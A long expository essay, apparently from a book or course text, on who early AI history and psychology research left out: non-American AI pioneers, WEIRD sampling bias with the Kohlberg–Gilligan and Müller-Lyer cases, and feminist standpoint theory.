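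Jiang first left China in 1979, for an AI conference in Tokyo. Chinese researchers founded a national AI association in 1981, partly to separate the field from pseudoscience, according to Noema. In 1983, *Artificial Intelligence Research in the People's Republic of China*, by Jiang and two colleagues, described Chinese work for American readers in AI Magazine. The magazine's website lists the three by their given names, as "Xinsong", "Guoning" and "Yu", so someone searching for Jiang's surname could easily miss the paper. By 1987 he was one of seven chief scientists in a state research programme worth more than ten billion yuan. For most of his career his own government held him back, though American export controls later kept some robotic equipment from Chinese factories.

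China also offers a rare case of a researcher tracing a new method to his own intellectual tradition. In the late 1970s the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun found a way to prove geometry theorems by computer by turning them into algebraic equations. Specialists abroad adopted it. Wu said he owed the idea to ancient Chinese mathematics, which emphasized procedures for calculating. By contrast, Newell and Simon's theorem prover had searched for proofs in formal logic. Wu may be right about the origin of his method, but scientists can be wrong about where their ideas came from.

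### India and Raj Reddy

Indian researchers faced no such political campaigns, but they had few computers and little money. Rangaswamy Narasimhan led the team that built an early Indian computer at the Tata Institute in Bombay, then worked on pattern recognition at the University of Illinois from 1961 to 1964, according to *Artificial intelligence in India*. He later started some of India's first AI research. itihaasa Research and Digital's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018) dates what was probably the first Indian AI course to the late 1960s. H. N. Mahabala taught it at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur after a year at MIT, where he had got to know Minsky's work first-hand.

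India began a national AI programme in 1986 with help from the United Nations. Each of its main centres received 15 million rupees over about nine years, probably less than a million dollars, and together they produced about fifteen PhDs. Some projects addressed needs that no one had listed at Dartmouth. For example, Eklavya, a program from Madras, helped community health workers deal with symptoms of illness in toddlers.

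Reddy took another route, growing up in a village of about 500 people without electricity, where he learned to write with his finger in sand. His father kept the elder sons at home to look after the land, and Reddy could go to college because he was, as he put it, "the one that was not needed". After an engineering degree in Madras he went to Australia, where he first saw a computer and read Newell, Simon and McCarthy. He considered the United States the centre of computing, and because he wanted to do AI, he applied to only two graduate schools, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

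At Stanford, McCarthy suggested that a student might build a system to recognise speech, and Reddy volunteered. He began with vowels. He told Markoff that Indian scripts list the vowels first and group the consonants by pronunciation, so he had learned as a child much of what a linguist would have told him. This knowledge helped him start, but he chose the subject because the laboratory had new equipment for recording speech. He moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1969 and became founding director of its Robotics Institute in 1979. According to The Siasat Daily, in 1994 he became the first person of Asian origin to receive the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

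Reddy's career shows that the American laboratories would accept a talented foreigner who reached them, but not how many equally talented people never did. His work in those laboratories counted as American AI.

### Does the Dartmouth story leave people out?

AI's own developers have written most of its histories, usually "from a narrowly American perspective", as Garvey (2018) complains in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a collection of historical studies that includes Kirtchik's, calls the invention of AI at Dartmouth an "origin myth". Part of the criticism is that historians who begin in 1956 tend to follow the name "artificial intelligence", the men who met under it, and their students. They are therefore unlikely to come across Vapnik, who worked under another label, or Jiang, who could not meet any of them.

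American accounts could also distort well-known foreign work. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year, $500 million project to build new computers and AI software. Garvey recounts how Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, praised the project in Tokyo and then warned at home that it threatened American economic power. His warnings helped win a billion-dollar military programme for American AI. The Japanese had not planned any commercial products, but American computer scientists called the project a failure when Japan did not come to dominate the world's computer industry. They did not judge their own programmes by the same standard.

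The critics have their own difficulty in deciding where the history of AI should stop. *An introduction to the history of AI* connects AI with management techniques going back to the 1500s, a view so broad that it is hard to say what the history would exclude. Adding national founders also carries risks. Chinese textbooks have begun to include the cybernetics of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as part of the history of AI, and Urbanomic's *Between the Human and the Machinic* warns against assuming that he belongs there.

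Defenders of the usual story can reply that American work did set the field's methods. At the main international conference in 1977, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, or people whom Simon or his students had trained. Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov developed their ideas in opposition to an American program. A Soviet participant at Tbilisi complained that the American papers lacked theory but conceded that the work was "effective".

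This reply is correct about influence in the 1960s and 1970s, and a history of that influence should give the American laboratories most of the space. But their influence owed a great deal to ARPA's money and to computers that others could not afford. It also did not reliably indicate which ideas would last. The leading American laboratories favoured symbolic AI in those years, while in Moscow Vapnik and Chervonenkis were developing their theory of learning. Even Vapnik became widely known in the West only after he moved to Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, around 1990.

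## How psychology's narrow samples became claims about everyone

Most of the people psychologists studied came from the countries where most of the researchers worked. In 1960, an American psychologist studying memory or reasoning usually tested American students, because they were nearby and cost little. Newell and Simon, too, modelled human problem-solving on the recorded reasoning of a few people. Testing whoever is at hand is a sensible way to begin, but psychologists often described the results as facts about human beings.

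### From students to people

Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds that students turn down a small sum of money if they think the person offering it is being unfair. She reports that people punish unfairness. Someone else later runs the same experiment in a Bolivian village, where people accept the small sums. By then the Ohio result is in the textbooks, so the second researcher has to explain what is different about the villagers, although it would make just as much sense to ask what is different about the Ohio students.

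*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) points out that psychologists rarely defend generalising from narrow samples because they rarely state that they are doing it. A typical article describes an effect and gives the participants' ages and sexes but little else about them, and readers take the result to apply to everybody. The paper coined the acronym WEIRD for the usual participants, who come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to The Transmitter's *Psychology research skews mostly white and wealthy*, the psychologist Cristine Legare baffles colleagues when she asks how many of them consider themselves "Western ethnopsychologists".

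Paper titles can suggest which groups authors regard as ordinary. De Almeida, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *To Whom National Culture Matters*, searched the titles and abstracts of 78,105 articles from 69 journals in social psychology and related fields. Only a quarter of the articles mentioned any country or nationality there. The share was 13% in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and 76% in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*. Earlier studies they cite found that titles named the country less often when participants were American. Titles are short, and the article itself may still name the country, but authors seem to expect readers to want to know when a study took place in Kenya but not when it took place in Michigan.

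*The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) cites an analysis of eight journals from 2007, in which authors were less likely to mention gender or race in the title if most of their participants were men or white.

### How large the error can be

A narrow sample misleads when the people in it differ from everyone else. The group that psychologists study makes up 12% of humanity. If that group averaged 60 points on a test and everyone else averaged 50, the world average would be 0.12 × 60 + 0.88 × 50, or 51.2. A researcher who tested only the studied group would report 60, overestimating the world average by 8.8 points.

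In general, if the studied group is a share w of humanity, and its average differs from everyone else's by a gap d, the miss is

(1 − w) × d.

The number of people tested does not appear in the formula. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. Chance will typically put the estimate of the studied group's average off by about 1.5 points with 100 participants and 0.15 points with 10,000. The 8.8-point miss remains in both cases, so the larger study gives the researcher more confidence in a wrong number. Someone who tested only the other 88% of humanity would miss by w × d, or 1.2 points.

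If d is close to zero, the narrow sample does no harm. But researchers can't measure d by testing more students in Ohio. Henrich and colleagues accept generalising from one group if there is evidence either that the trait hardly varies between populations or that the group lies near the middle of the human range.

The formula also simplifies by using a single average for everyone outside the studied group, though a Japanese accountant and a Tanzanian forager may differ from each other as much as either does from an American student. And it assumes that the test measures the same thing everywhere.

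### Who takes part in psychology studies

In *The neglected 95%* (2008), the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett examined the samples in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association. The United States supplied 68% of them, and Western countries, with about 12% of the world's people, together supplied 96%. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Arnett thought psychologists would bristle if the journal's title mentioned those undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues estimated that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as someone from outside the West.

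Thalmayer, Arnett and colleagues repeated the count for the same journals ten years later. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (2026), Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues counted 1,293 samples in five British Psychological Society journals.

| Count | Journals | Years | American samples | All Western samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The neglected 95%* | Six American | 2003–2007 | 68% | 96% |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | The same six | 2014–2018 | 62% | About 93% |
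| Petrutiu and colleagues | Five British | 2021–2023 | 18% | 68% |

The British figures look much better, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. When an article did not name the participants' country and all its authors worked in one country, Thalmayer and colleagues assumed that the participants lived there too. Petrutiu and colleagues recorded such samples, 13% of the total, as unspecified. They think many of these samples were probably Western, which could bring the Western share to about 80%. In the *British Journal of Psychology*, the country was missing for a quarter of the samples. In the leading journal *Psychological Science*, only 9% of the 69 samples from the first three months of 2023 came from outside the West, about the same share as in 2014, according to *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*.

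Adding a few foreign samples does little to correct the average. Suppose the usual group makes up a share w of humanity, and its average differs from everyone else's by d. If a share s of all samples comes from that group, and the samples are equally large, the combined average is off by (s − w) × d. For a group that is 12% of humanity and differs by 10 points, the error is 8.8 points when all samples come from it, 8.4 when 96% do, and 6.8 when 80% do.

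Students made up 39% of American samples in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2014–2018, down from 67%. Researchers had largely replaced them with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers are also younger, better educated and less religious than the general population.

Psychology also admits many more women now than when Yerkes turned Eleanor Gibson away, but this has not made its samples global. *WEIRD psychological science* examined 921,411 authors of psychology articles and found about as many women as men, though women may still be underrepresented given how many work in the field. Most authors came from Western countries, especially in the highest-impact journals.

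### Kohlberg, Gilligan and moral development

A psychologist studying their own society can also leave out its women and girls. In the 1950s Lawrence Kohlberg, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, interviewed 72 boys aged 10 to 16 about moral dilemmas. In the best known, reprinted in EBSCO's *Gender and Morality*, a woman is dying, and a druggist is charging more than her husband, Heinz, can pay for a drug that might save her. The boys were asked whether Heinz should steal it.

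Kohlberg worked out six stages of moral development from the reasons boys gave for their answers, regardless of whether they said yes or no. At stage 1, a child obeys rules to avoid punishment. At stage 3, a person tries to be good in the eyes of family and friends, and at stage 4, a person wants to uphold the law and keep society in order. At stages 5 and 6, which few people reach, a person judges the laws themselves by general principles, such as a right to life. Kohlberg believed that people everywhere go through the stages in this order, though some stop early.

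Carol Gilligan had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she wrote that women often seemed to stop at stage 3, and that psychologists had blamed the women rather than the scale. She compared two eleven-year-olds, whom she called Jake and Amy. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worries that Heinz might go to jail and his wife might get sick again with nobody to help her. She wants him to borrow the money or persuade the druggist. Kohlberg's scoring puts Amy about a full stage below Jake. Gilligan thought Amy was reasoning well about how to look after people who depend on one another, which the scale did not measure. She called this a care orientation and contrasted it with a justice orientation, which starts from rights and rules.

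Gilligan's own evidence was thin. Her best-known study covered 29 American women who were deciding whether to have an abortion, with no men for comparison. The psychologist John Broughton pointed out that women in her transcripts often spoke fluently about rights and rules. The anthropologist Carol Stack, who studied Black Americans returning from northern cities to the rural South, found that men and women there described their moral obligations in much the same way. If Stack was right, Gilligan had treated a difference between some American men and women as true of the sexes in general.

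Researchers then tested her claims on many more people. If Kohlberg's scale underrated women, women should score lower on it. In 1984 Lawrence Walker reviewed results from 108 samples and found very few in which the sexes differed much. Where men scored higher, they often had more schooling or better jobs than the women. The psychologist Diana Baumrind disputed this reading. If Walker was right, d was close to zero, and a scale built on boys gave about the right average for girls.

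Walker reviewed only studies that used Kohlberg's measures, so equal averages could not settle whether those measures left out care. A school that graded only arithmetic might give boys and girls the same average mark, but those marks would not measure their writing.

In *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), Jaffee and Hyde combined studies that measured care and justice separately. The gaps were small: women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on care, and men scored 0.19 higher on justice. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that the evidence did not strongly support the idea that care is mainly women's way of reasoning and justice mainly men's.

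Later reviews of related abilities do little to change this. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) combined 19 studies of how readily people notice that a situation raises a moral question, and found that women scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Levesque, 2015) describes a review of 40 studies with 6,100 participants that found a larger difference. Women were clearly more reluctant than men to cause harm, even when it would save more people, but they weighed the consequences almost as much.

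Two parts of Gilligan's critique have survived. Kohlberg had no right to present boys' development as human development before he had studied girls, even if the averages later turned out to be similar. Most moral psychologists also now accept that caring for particular people can be mature moral reasoning, and Kohlberg came to agree that his dilemmas had concentrated on justice. Gilligan's claim that women and men reason in two different voices has found little support.

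Kohlberg's sample also left out people from other societies, and this gap mattered more for his average scores. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. People in very different societies went through the first four stages in roughly the order Kohlberg had described, even though his theory began with 72 boys around Chicago. But almost nobody in traditional village societies scored at stage 5 or above. Snarey thought the scoring was partly at fault because it favoured the ideals of educated city dwellers. On Israeli kibbutzim, for example, people defended equality and shared responsibility as matters of principle, but the scoring manual barely covered such answers and could place them too low.

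### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Eyesight seems a safer subject for universal claims than moral ideas, which most people expect to vary between cultures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends. The line whose fins fold back over it, like arrowheads, looks shorter than the line whose fins spread outward. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the illusion to support an influential theory of how the mind is organised. People who have just measured the lines still see one as longer, so Fodor argued that vision works independently of what a person knows.

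Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich objected in 2006 that through most of history people had probably not seen the Müller-Lyer illusion. They relied on a 1966 study by Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits, who showed drawings of the illusion to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world and asked which line was longer. For students at Northwestern University, near Chicago, the line that looked shorter had to be about a fifth longer before the two seemed equal. For San foragers in the Kalahari Desert, the average effect could not be distinguished from zero. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among boxes and square rooms learn to see the fins at the ends of the lines as corners, which give clues to distance.

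Henrich and colleagues made this the first example in their 2010 article. They asked what psychologists could be sure does not vary if something as basic as vision can. They noted that two populations showed no detectable effect, while the American students showed the strongest effect. The samples included only 30 American students and 46 San.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion. They draw on several kinds of experiment:

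- Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. Shown the illusion, the fish swam to the line that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants.
- A laser survey of hills, trees and grass showed that lines with outward fins in an image tend to come from longer objects in the scene, even without any buildings.
- The illusion also works with curves, with dots and even with pictures of faces in place of the fins.
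- Blindfolded people who run a finger over raised lines feel the illusion about as strongly as sighted people see it. So do people blind from birth.
- Surgeons in India removed cataracts from nine children, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind since birth. When the eyepatches came off two days later, all nine children saw every version of the illusion.

Henrich and others had objected in 2022 that the group of children was tiny, that the measure was crude, and that nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in life. Nine children are too few to show how strong the effect was. But if each child had guessed once, the chance of all nine picking the same line as other people would have been 1 in 512. And a child who can at best make out light, dark and movement has not spent years looking at the corners of rooms.

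Amir and Firestone also reexamined Segall's data. The testers worked through interpreters, and one admitted wanting to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Segall's team excluded many participants, more than half in some groups, including people who always chose the line with outward fins. With everyone included, the Zulu would have been closer to the Western groups, though most of their houses were round. The Bété of Ivory Coast, who had rectangular houses, doors and windows, showed one of the weakest effects. Decades earlier, W. H. R. Rivers had found a stronger illusion among two forest peoples of southern India than among the English.

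These problems count heavily against the idea that square rooms produce the illusion, but they do not prove that people everywhere see it equally strongly. Amir and Firestone mainly dispute the claim that culture creates the illusion. Experience could still strengthen or weaken an effect that everyone has, and Segall's data are too poor to show whether it does. Researchers have since compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, and reported large differences with other visual illusions. *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?* (Amir and Pitt, 2026) proposes that researchers distinguish between the different effects culture might have, using visual illusions as one example.

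Amir and Firestone find the general case against narrow samples largely convincing. That case never depended on the Müller-Lyer illusion, because psychologists who had tested only students could not have known whether the San saw it. But Henrich and colleagues also claimed that people vary, and their Müller-Lyer example relied on a study with serious flaws that its authors had partly acknowledged.

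### Results that held elsewhere and results that did not

Other illusions have held up under at least one change of sample. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes an experiment in which literacy made no detectable difference to how people saw 22 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer. In other areas of psychology, findings have often held only in part.

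Ideas about plants and animals, for example, vary between populations in some ways but not in others. American students think a robin is a very typical bird because it looks like many other birds. Itza Maya villagers in Guatemala choose the wild turkey, which does not look much like other birds but matters a great deal in their culture. American city children under seven reason about animals by comparing them with people, and will even extend a fact about humans to bugs more readily than a fact about bugs to bees. Rural Native American children in Wisconsin and Yukatek Maya children in Mexico do not reason this way. Yet all the populations that Henrich and colleagues discuss sort living things into groups within larger groups, and all find kinds such as trout or maple the most useful for guessing what one living thing has in common with another.

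Henrich and colleagues compare studying city children's ideas about nature to studying normal growth in malnourished children. This comparison overcorrects for psychology's narrow samples. City children may be unusual in human history, but more than half the world's people now live in towns and cities, so a psychologist describing children today cannot treat them as the exception.

Languages also differ in how they describe space. English and Dutch speakers usually say that a cup is to the left or right of something, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, use fixed directions, much like north and south. In one experiment, people saw an arrow on a table that pointed to their right, which was north. They then turned around to a second table and picked the arrow that matched. Dutch speakers chose the one that pointed to their right, which was now south, and Tzeltal speakers chose the one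 that still pointed north. In similar tests, four-year-old German children and four species of great ape all preferred fixed directions. Adult speakers of Hai||om in Namibia also have this preference, so a psychologist who had studied only Europeans might wrongly conclude that children naturally grow out of it. Researchers still disagree about whether language causes these differences.

Economic games produced some of the largest gaps. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. In industrialised countries, where most of the players were students, proposers usually offered 40 to 50%, and responders often rejected offers below about 30%. In 2000 Martin Nowak and two colleagues published a mathematical model of how evolution could have given human beings this sense of fairness. The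 model produced the students' results only if players knew how others had behaved before.

Anthropologists and economists then ran the ultimatum game in 23 small-scale societies. In some, including the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, people made low offers and accepted them, as the model had predicted before Nowak's team added reputation. Henrich and colleagues remark that researchers who knew only Tsimane villages would have stopped at the simpler model and thought it explained humanity. The Americans were near the high end of the range, but the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made even higher offers. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more of what they needed.

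It is less clear what these gaps measure. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that players in different places may have the same sense of fairness but understand the game differently. In nearly half of the small-scale societies, people rejected offers more often as they rose above an even split, which puzzled the experimenters. In parts of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, so a player there might refuse a generous offer to avoid the debt. Experimenters could test this by describing the money differently, for example as wages or as a gift, and checking whether the gap between societies shrinks.

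## What standpoint theory says and how it is disputed

If Baumard and Sperber are right about the ultimatum game, a New Guinean who turned down a generous offer knew, as the experimenter did not, that accepting a gift creates obligations. Standpoint theorists think such cases follow a pattern in which people with little power are often well placed to notice things that people with more power miss, especially about how that power works.

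Feminist scholars developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s and have argued about it ever since. Its main proponents' views differ a good deal, but none of them seems to have held the view that critics often attack, that a woman knows better simply because she is a woman.

### From the factory to the household

The philosopher Sandra Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) traces standpoint theory to G. W. F. Hegel, who thought one could understand masters and slaves better by starting from what the slave does. A master can order dinner without knowing how it is made, but the slave has to know that and also what angers the master. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels made a similar argument about factories. An owner may see wages as a fair price agreed by both sides, but Marx thought workers were better placed to see that their labour produces the owner's profit. In the 1920s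 the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács turned this into a theory of the standpoint of the proletariat, the class that lives by selling its labour.

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended the argument to women. *The Feminist Standpoint* (Hartsock, 2020; first published in 1983) starts from the division of labour between the sexes. Women, like men, help produce what a household lives on, but they also bear and raise children and keep everyone fed and clean. Hartsock argued that feminists could begin to build a standpoint on this work but would need more to complete it. She also drew on a psychoanalytic theory that, because mothers do most of the childcare, a boy becomes a man by breaking away from his mother and her daily concerns, and so learns to prize detachment. Hartsock called the result "abstract masculinity", which Changfoot (2004) examines as one of the foundations of Hartsock's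 theory.

The psychoanalytic part drew the sharpest criticism. According to Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, Harding objected in 1986 that the outlook these theorists ascribed to women closely resembled one that advocates of a pan-African world view ascribed to both African men and African women. If so, that outlook could hardly come from how mothers raise girls. Hartsock later said little about this part of her argument and relied on the part about work.

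*The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, points out that Lukács had warned against applying his theory to any group other than workers. He thought workers had a special view of society because they must work or die, and that without this basis the theory would become "a new conceptual mythology". Hartsock can answer that people also die if nobody feeds and raises them. That is true, but it does not show that women share one view of society, because some women, such as a duchess with a cook and a nursemaid, do very little of this work.

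The sociologist Dorothy Smith, who taught in Canada, was also a Marxist, and in *Feminism and Marxism* (1977) she looked for a way to join the two movements. Her most influential argument was about her own profession. She argued that women do most of the work of looking after people's bodies and homes, which frees some men to spend their days on abstract ideas. The better the women do this work, the less the men notice it, so a professor whose meals and laundry are always done for him may well leave that work out of his theory of society.

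Women who did both kinds of work had to keep switching between them, and Smith called the result a "bifurcated consciousness". As a remedy, she proposed that sociologists begin their research with what people actually do all day and then ask which institutions make them do it. Hartsock wanted a theory of society as a whole, while Smith mainly wanted sociologists to work differently. The Dartmouth proposal's list of topics included nothing about looking after people, which fits Smith's description of men absorbed in abstract work, but the organisers may instead have left such things out because they seemed too hard for a machine.

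### The outsider within

Hartsock and Smith wrote mostly about women in general. Patricia Hill Collins, in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), began with Black women in the United States. In 1940, almost 60% of those with jobs were domestic workers, who cooked and cleaned for white families and often raised their children. These workers saw at close quarters that their employers owed their status largely to racism rather than talent, but they could never belong to the family. Collins called this position the "outsider within".

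One of her examples comes from the sociologist Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic worker for six months for her research. While Rollins was eating lunch in a kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there. She took out a pad, wrote field notes for ten minutes, finished her lunch and went back to work, and they gave no sign of noticing. A servant who is overlooked in this way can learn a great deal about her employers.

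Collins thought that Black women in sociology were in a similar position. Only 21 of the 145 Black sociologists who earned doctorates between 1945 and 1972 were women. Black women in the field had learned its theories, but those theories often did not match their lives. Some of the mismatches were omissions. White male sociologists thought it normal to apply findings about white men to everybody, but Black women tended to see this as a mistake, years before anyone coined the acronym WEIRD. Other mismatches were distortions, such as the thesis that domineering mothers ruled Black families. Black feminists also questioned white feminists, who made claims about "women" without saying which women they meant.

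Collins did not think marginality always helps, and she quotes another writer's remark that it debilitates some people and stimulates others. She also extends the method beyond Black women, ending with advice to sociologists in general to put more trust in their own biographies as a source of ideas.

### Haraway and Harding on objectivity

Feminists had shown that scientists' claims depend on history and interests, and some had concluded that science is only a contest for power. Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, worried that this conclusion left no reason to believe feminists' claims either. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) wanted to acknowledge that every claim is made from a particular position and still call some claims true.

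Haraway compared knowledge to eyesight. A dog, an insect and a spy satellite each pick up some things and miss others because of how their eyes or cameras work. She called it the "god trick" when scientists write as if they saw everything from nowhere. Situated knowledge, by contrast, is understood as coming from a particular bodily, social and historical position, so others can ask what a person in that position might have missed. Haraway also rejected relativism, the view that all positions are equally good, as a god trick, because a relativist claims to stand everywhere at once.

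Haraway trusted the view from below less than Hartsock did. She saw good reason to think that people see better from there, but warned that seeing from below takes skill and that admirers easily romanticise the view. She also denied that there is any single feminist standpoint.

Harding tried to turn these ideas into a rule for doing research. She argued that repeating experiments exposes only the values on which researchers differ. If ten psychologists repeat a study and one lets his politics affect the scoring, his results will stand out and somebody will find the reason. But if all ten assume, as Kohlberg did, that it is enough to study boys, their results will agree and everyone will become more confident in them. Scientists also tend to apply their strictest methods to testing a hypothesis and have few rules for choosing which problem to study, where shared assumptions can do the most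 harm.

Harding therefore asked for "strong objectivity", meaning that researchers should examine their own background assumptions as critically as their data. Since a community has trouble seeing assumptions that all its members share, she advised starting from the lives of people it has pushed aside. She emphasised that those lives supply the questions but not necessarily the answers. To find out why a poor woman works two shifts, for example, a sociologist may have to study the people who set wages and bus timetables. Anyone can begin this way, as Hegel did without being a slave and Marx and Engels did without being factory workers.

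Harding considered keeping the old ideal of neutrality and applying better methods to the choice of problems. She rejected this because it suggests that scientists could arrive at ideas unaffected by their place in history. Her objection is not very convincing, because scientists can aim for neutrality without believing that anyone has ever fully achieved it. But the disagreement matters little in practice, since researchers who followed either ideal would have to check the same assumptions. Alison Adam later used feminist theories of knowledge to check such assumptions in AI programs.

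### How Longino's empiricism differs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* lists standpoint theory as one of three main approaches, along with postmodernism and empiricism. In the simplest version of feminist empiricism, sexist science is bad science that researchers produced by breaking the ordinary rules of evidence, and researchers who follow those rules will get rid of it.

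The philosopher Helen Longino thought that objectivity belongs to a community of scientists rather than to any single scientist, and depends on how well its members criticise one another. When everyone shares an assumption, it acquires "an invisibility that renders [it] unavailable for criticism", which lasts until someone comes along who does not share the assumption. She and Harding largely agree on this, but Longino did not say that some social positions give a better view than others. She wanted the community to include many of them.

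*Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong 2024) distinguishes two kinds of argument. Arguments from diversity explain how well a group does by how varied its members are, without ranking them. Arguments from epistemic advantage rest on the claim that certain people are better inquirers on certain subjects because of the position they come from. The two can lead to opposite decisions. For example, a department that studies poverty might have ten researchers who all grew up poor, and two equally trained applicants, one from a poor family and one from a rich family. On grounds of diversity, the department should probably hire the applicant from the rich family, but on grounds of epistemic advantage it should hire the one from the poor family.

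### Three separate theses

Standpoint theorists usually defend three theses together, but a person can accept one and reject another.

- Knowledge is situated. In Wylie's words, "social location systematically shapes and limits what we know". This covers what people have experienced, which concepts they have for it, and what they count as knowledge at all.
- A standpoint is an achievement. Nobody gets one just by being a woman or being poor. People have to work out, usually together, how their position affects them and what they and others believe.
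- Some disadvantaged positions give an epistemic advantage. People who hold them, and who have done that work, can be better placed than others to know about certain subjects.

The thesis that knowledge is situated is the easiest to accept, and it ranks nobody. A landlord's knowledge is as situated as a tenant's.

Naomi Weisstein and Rhoda Unger illustrate the achievement thesis. As women in the same cohort at Harvard, they shared a social location, but only Weisstein recognised the discrimination at the time, so only she had anything like a standpoint on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* also traces standpoints to shared political struggle. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has recently challenged the thesis, and Milanovich defended it in 2025, arguing that a standpoint has a critical purpose. Marginalised people can absorb false beliefs about themselves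 from society, so researchers should interpret what they say rather than simply accept it.

That defence lets a standpoint theorist dismiss any woman who disagrees by saying she has not yet achieved the standpoint, and then nothing any woman says could count against the theory. The Soviet philosophers who denounced cybernetics as "bourgeois" similarly claimed to speak for the working class, regardless of what workers thought about computers. A standpoint theorist can avoid this problem only by defining the achievement by what someone has done, such as comparing her experience with other people's and checking it against records, rather than by the conclusion she reaches.

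### The argument for epistemic advantage

Wylie illustrates the argument with Blanche, a Black housekeeper in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich white employers ignore her, so she overhears their conversations, and she also sees what they throw away. Her living depends on judging their moods and motives correctly. When something puzzles her, she asks an older woman who knows a great deal about the town's white families through the Black people who work for them. She works out what happened before the authorities do. Put generally, the argument runs like this:

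1. People low in a hierarchy have to learn how those above them think, because their pay or safety depends on it.
2. They also have experiences that those above them lack and have little reason to ask about.
3. Some of them compare the two views, usually with others in the same position, and notice assumptions that those above take for granted.
4. On some subjects, such as how the hierarchy itself works, a person who has done this will reach more accurate conclusions than an equally trained person who knows only the view from above.
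5. So on those subjects, some people low in a hierarchy have an epistemic advantage.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. The first three are plausible, and Eleanor Gibson, who had to master Clark Hull's system while doubting it, fits premise 1 quite well. But a person could have both views and still draw worse conclusions overall.

The words "equally trained" matter because, as Jeong notes, people with less power usually have less money, schooling and access to experts. His strong version of the thesis compares people who have the same resources. A weak version says only that oppressed people can see some things that others can't, which Jeong calls trivial. His example is a researcher from a low caste in India, who may be the best person to find out why low-caste women have trouble getting public relief after a flood, because she can talk with them easily and knows how they live. But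 development studies covers much more than that, and a statistician also has an advantage in parts of it. Everyone has an advantage on the subjects they are well placed to know. For the thesis to be interesting, someone has to define the subject on other grounds before checking who does better.

The word "better" is also ambiguous. Suppose 20 of 100 promotion decisions were unfair to women. An alert observer spots 18 of these but also wrongly suspects 16 of the 80 fair decisions. A less alert observer spots only 8 and wrongly suspects 4. The alert observer has made 18 mistakes and the other 16, even though the alert observer missed 2 unfair decisions and the other missed 12. Which of them judged better depends on how bad it is to miss an unfair decision compared with suspecting a fair one. Standpoint theorists mostly describe what marginal observers caught, but to support premise 4 they would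 also have to count the false alarms.

### Why primatologists changed their minds

Defenders of standpoint theory often cite the study of monkeys and apes. In the 1950s and 1960s, influential American researchers wrote that powerful males led baboon troops on the African savanna and held them together. They described females mainly as mothers and mates. By the 1980s, primatologists had a very different picture. Among baboons and many other monkeys, females stay in the group where they were born while males move away, so related females form its lasting core. Females also compete for rank, make alliances and choose among males. Many of the researchers who worked this out were women, including Thelma Rowell, Jeanne Altmann, Sarah Hrdy and Barbara Smuts.

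Someone arguing from position would say that women were more likely to wonder what the females were doing. But methods changed too. Early observers often wrote down whatever caught their eye. Altmann's 1974 comparison of ways to sample behaviour became a standard reference. In the method she is best known for, an observer picks one animal in advance and records everything it does for a fixed time. Suppose that in an hour males have one loud fight and females have twenty quiet bouts of grooming. Someone who notes what is striking might record the fight and four of the bouts, and so overestimate how common fights are, relative to grooming, by a factor of five. Following each animal in turn avoids that error, whoever the observer is.

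Men had found some of this earlier, so one did not have to be a woman to see it. In the 1950s Japanese primatologists, nearly all of them men, learned to recognise individual macaques, watched them for years and found that a daughter's rank depends on her mother's. A supporter of the theory can reply that these researchers were outsiders to American primatology, but they were not an oppressed group in Japan, so the example supports Longino better than Hartsock.

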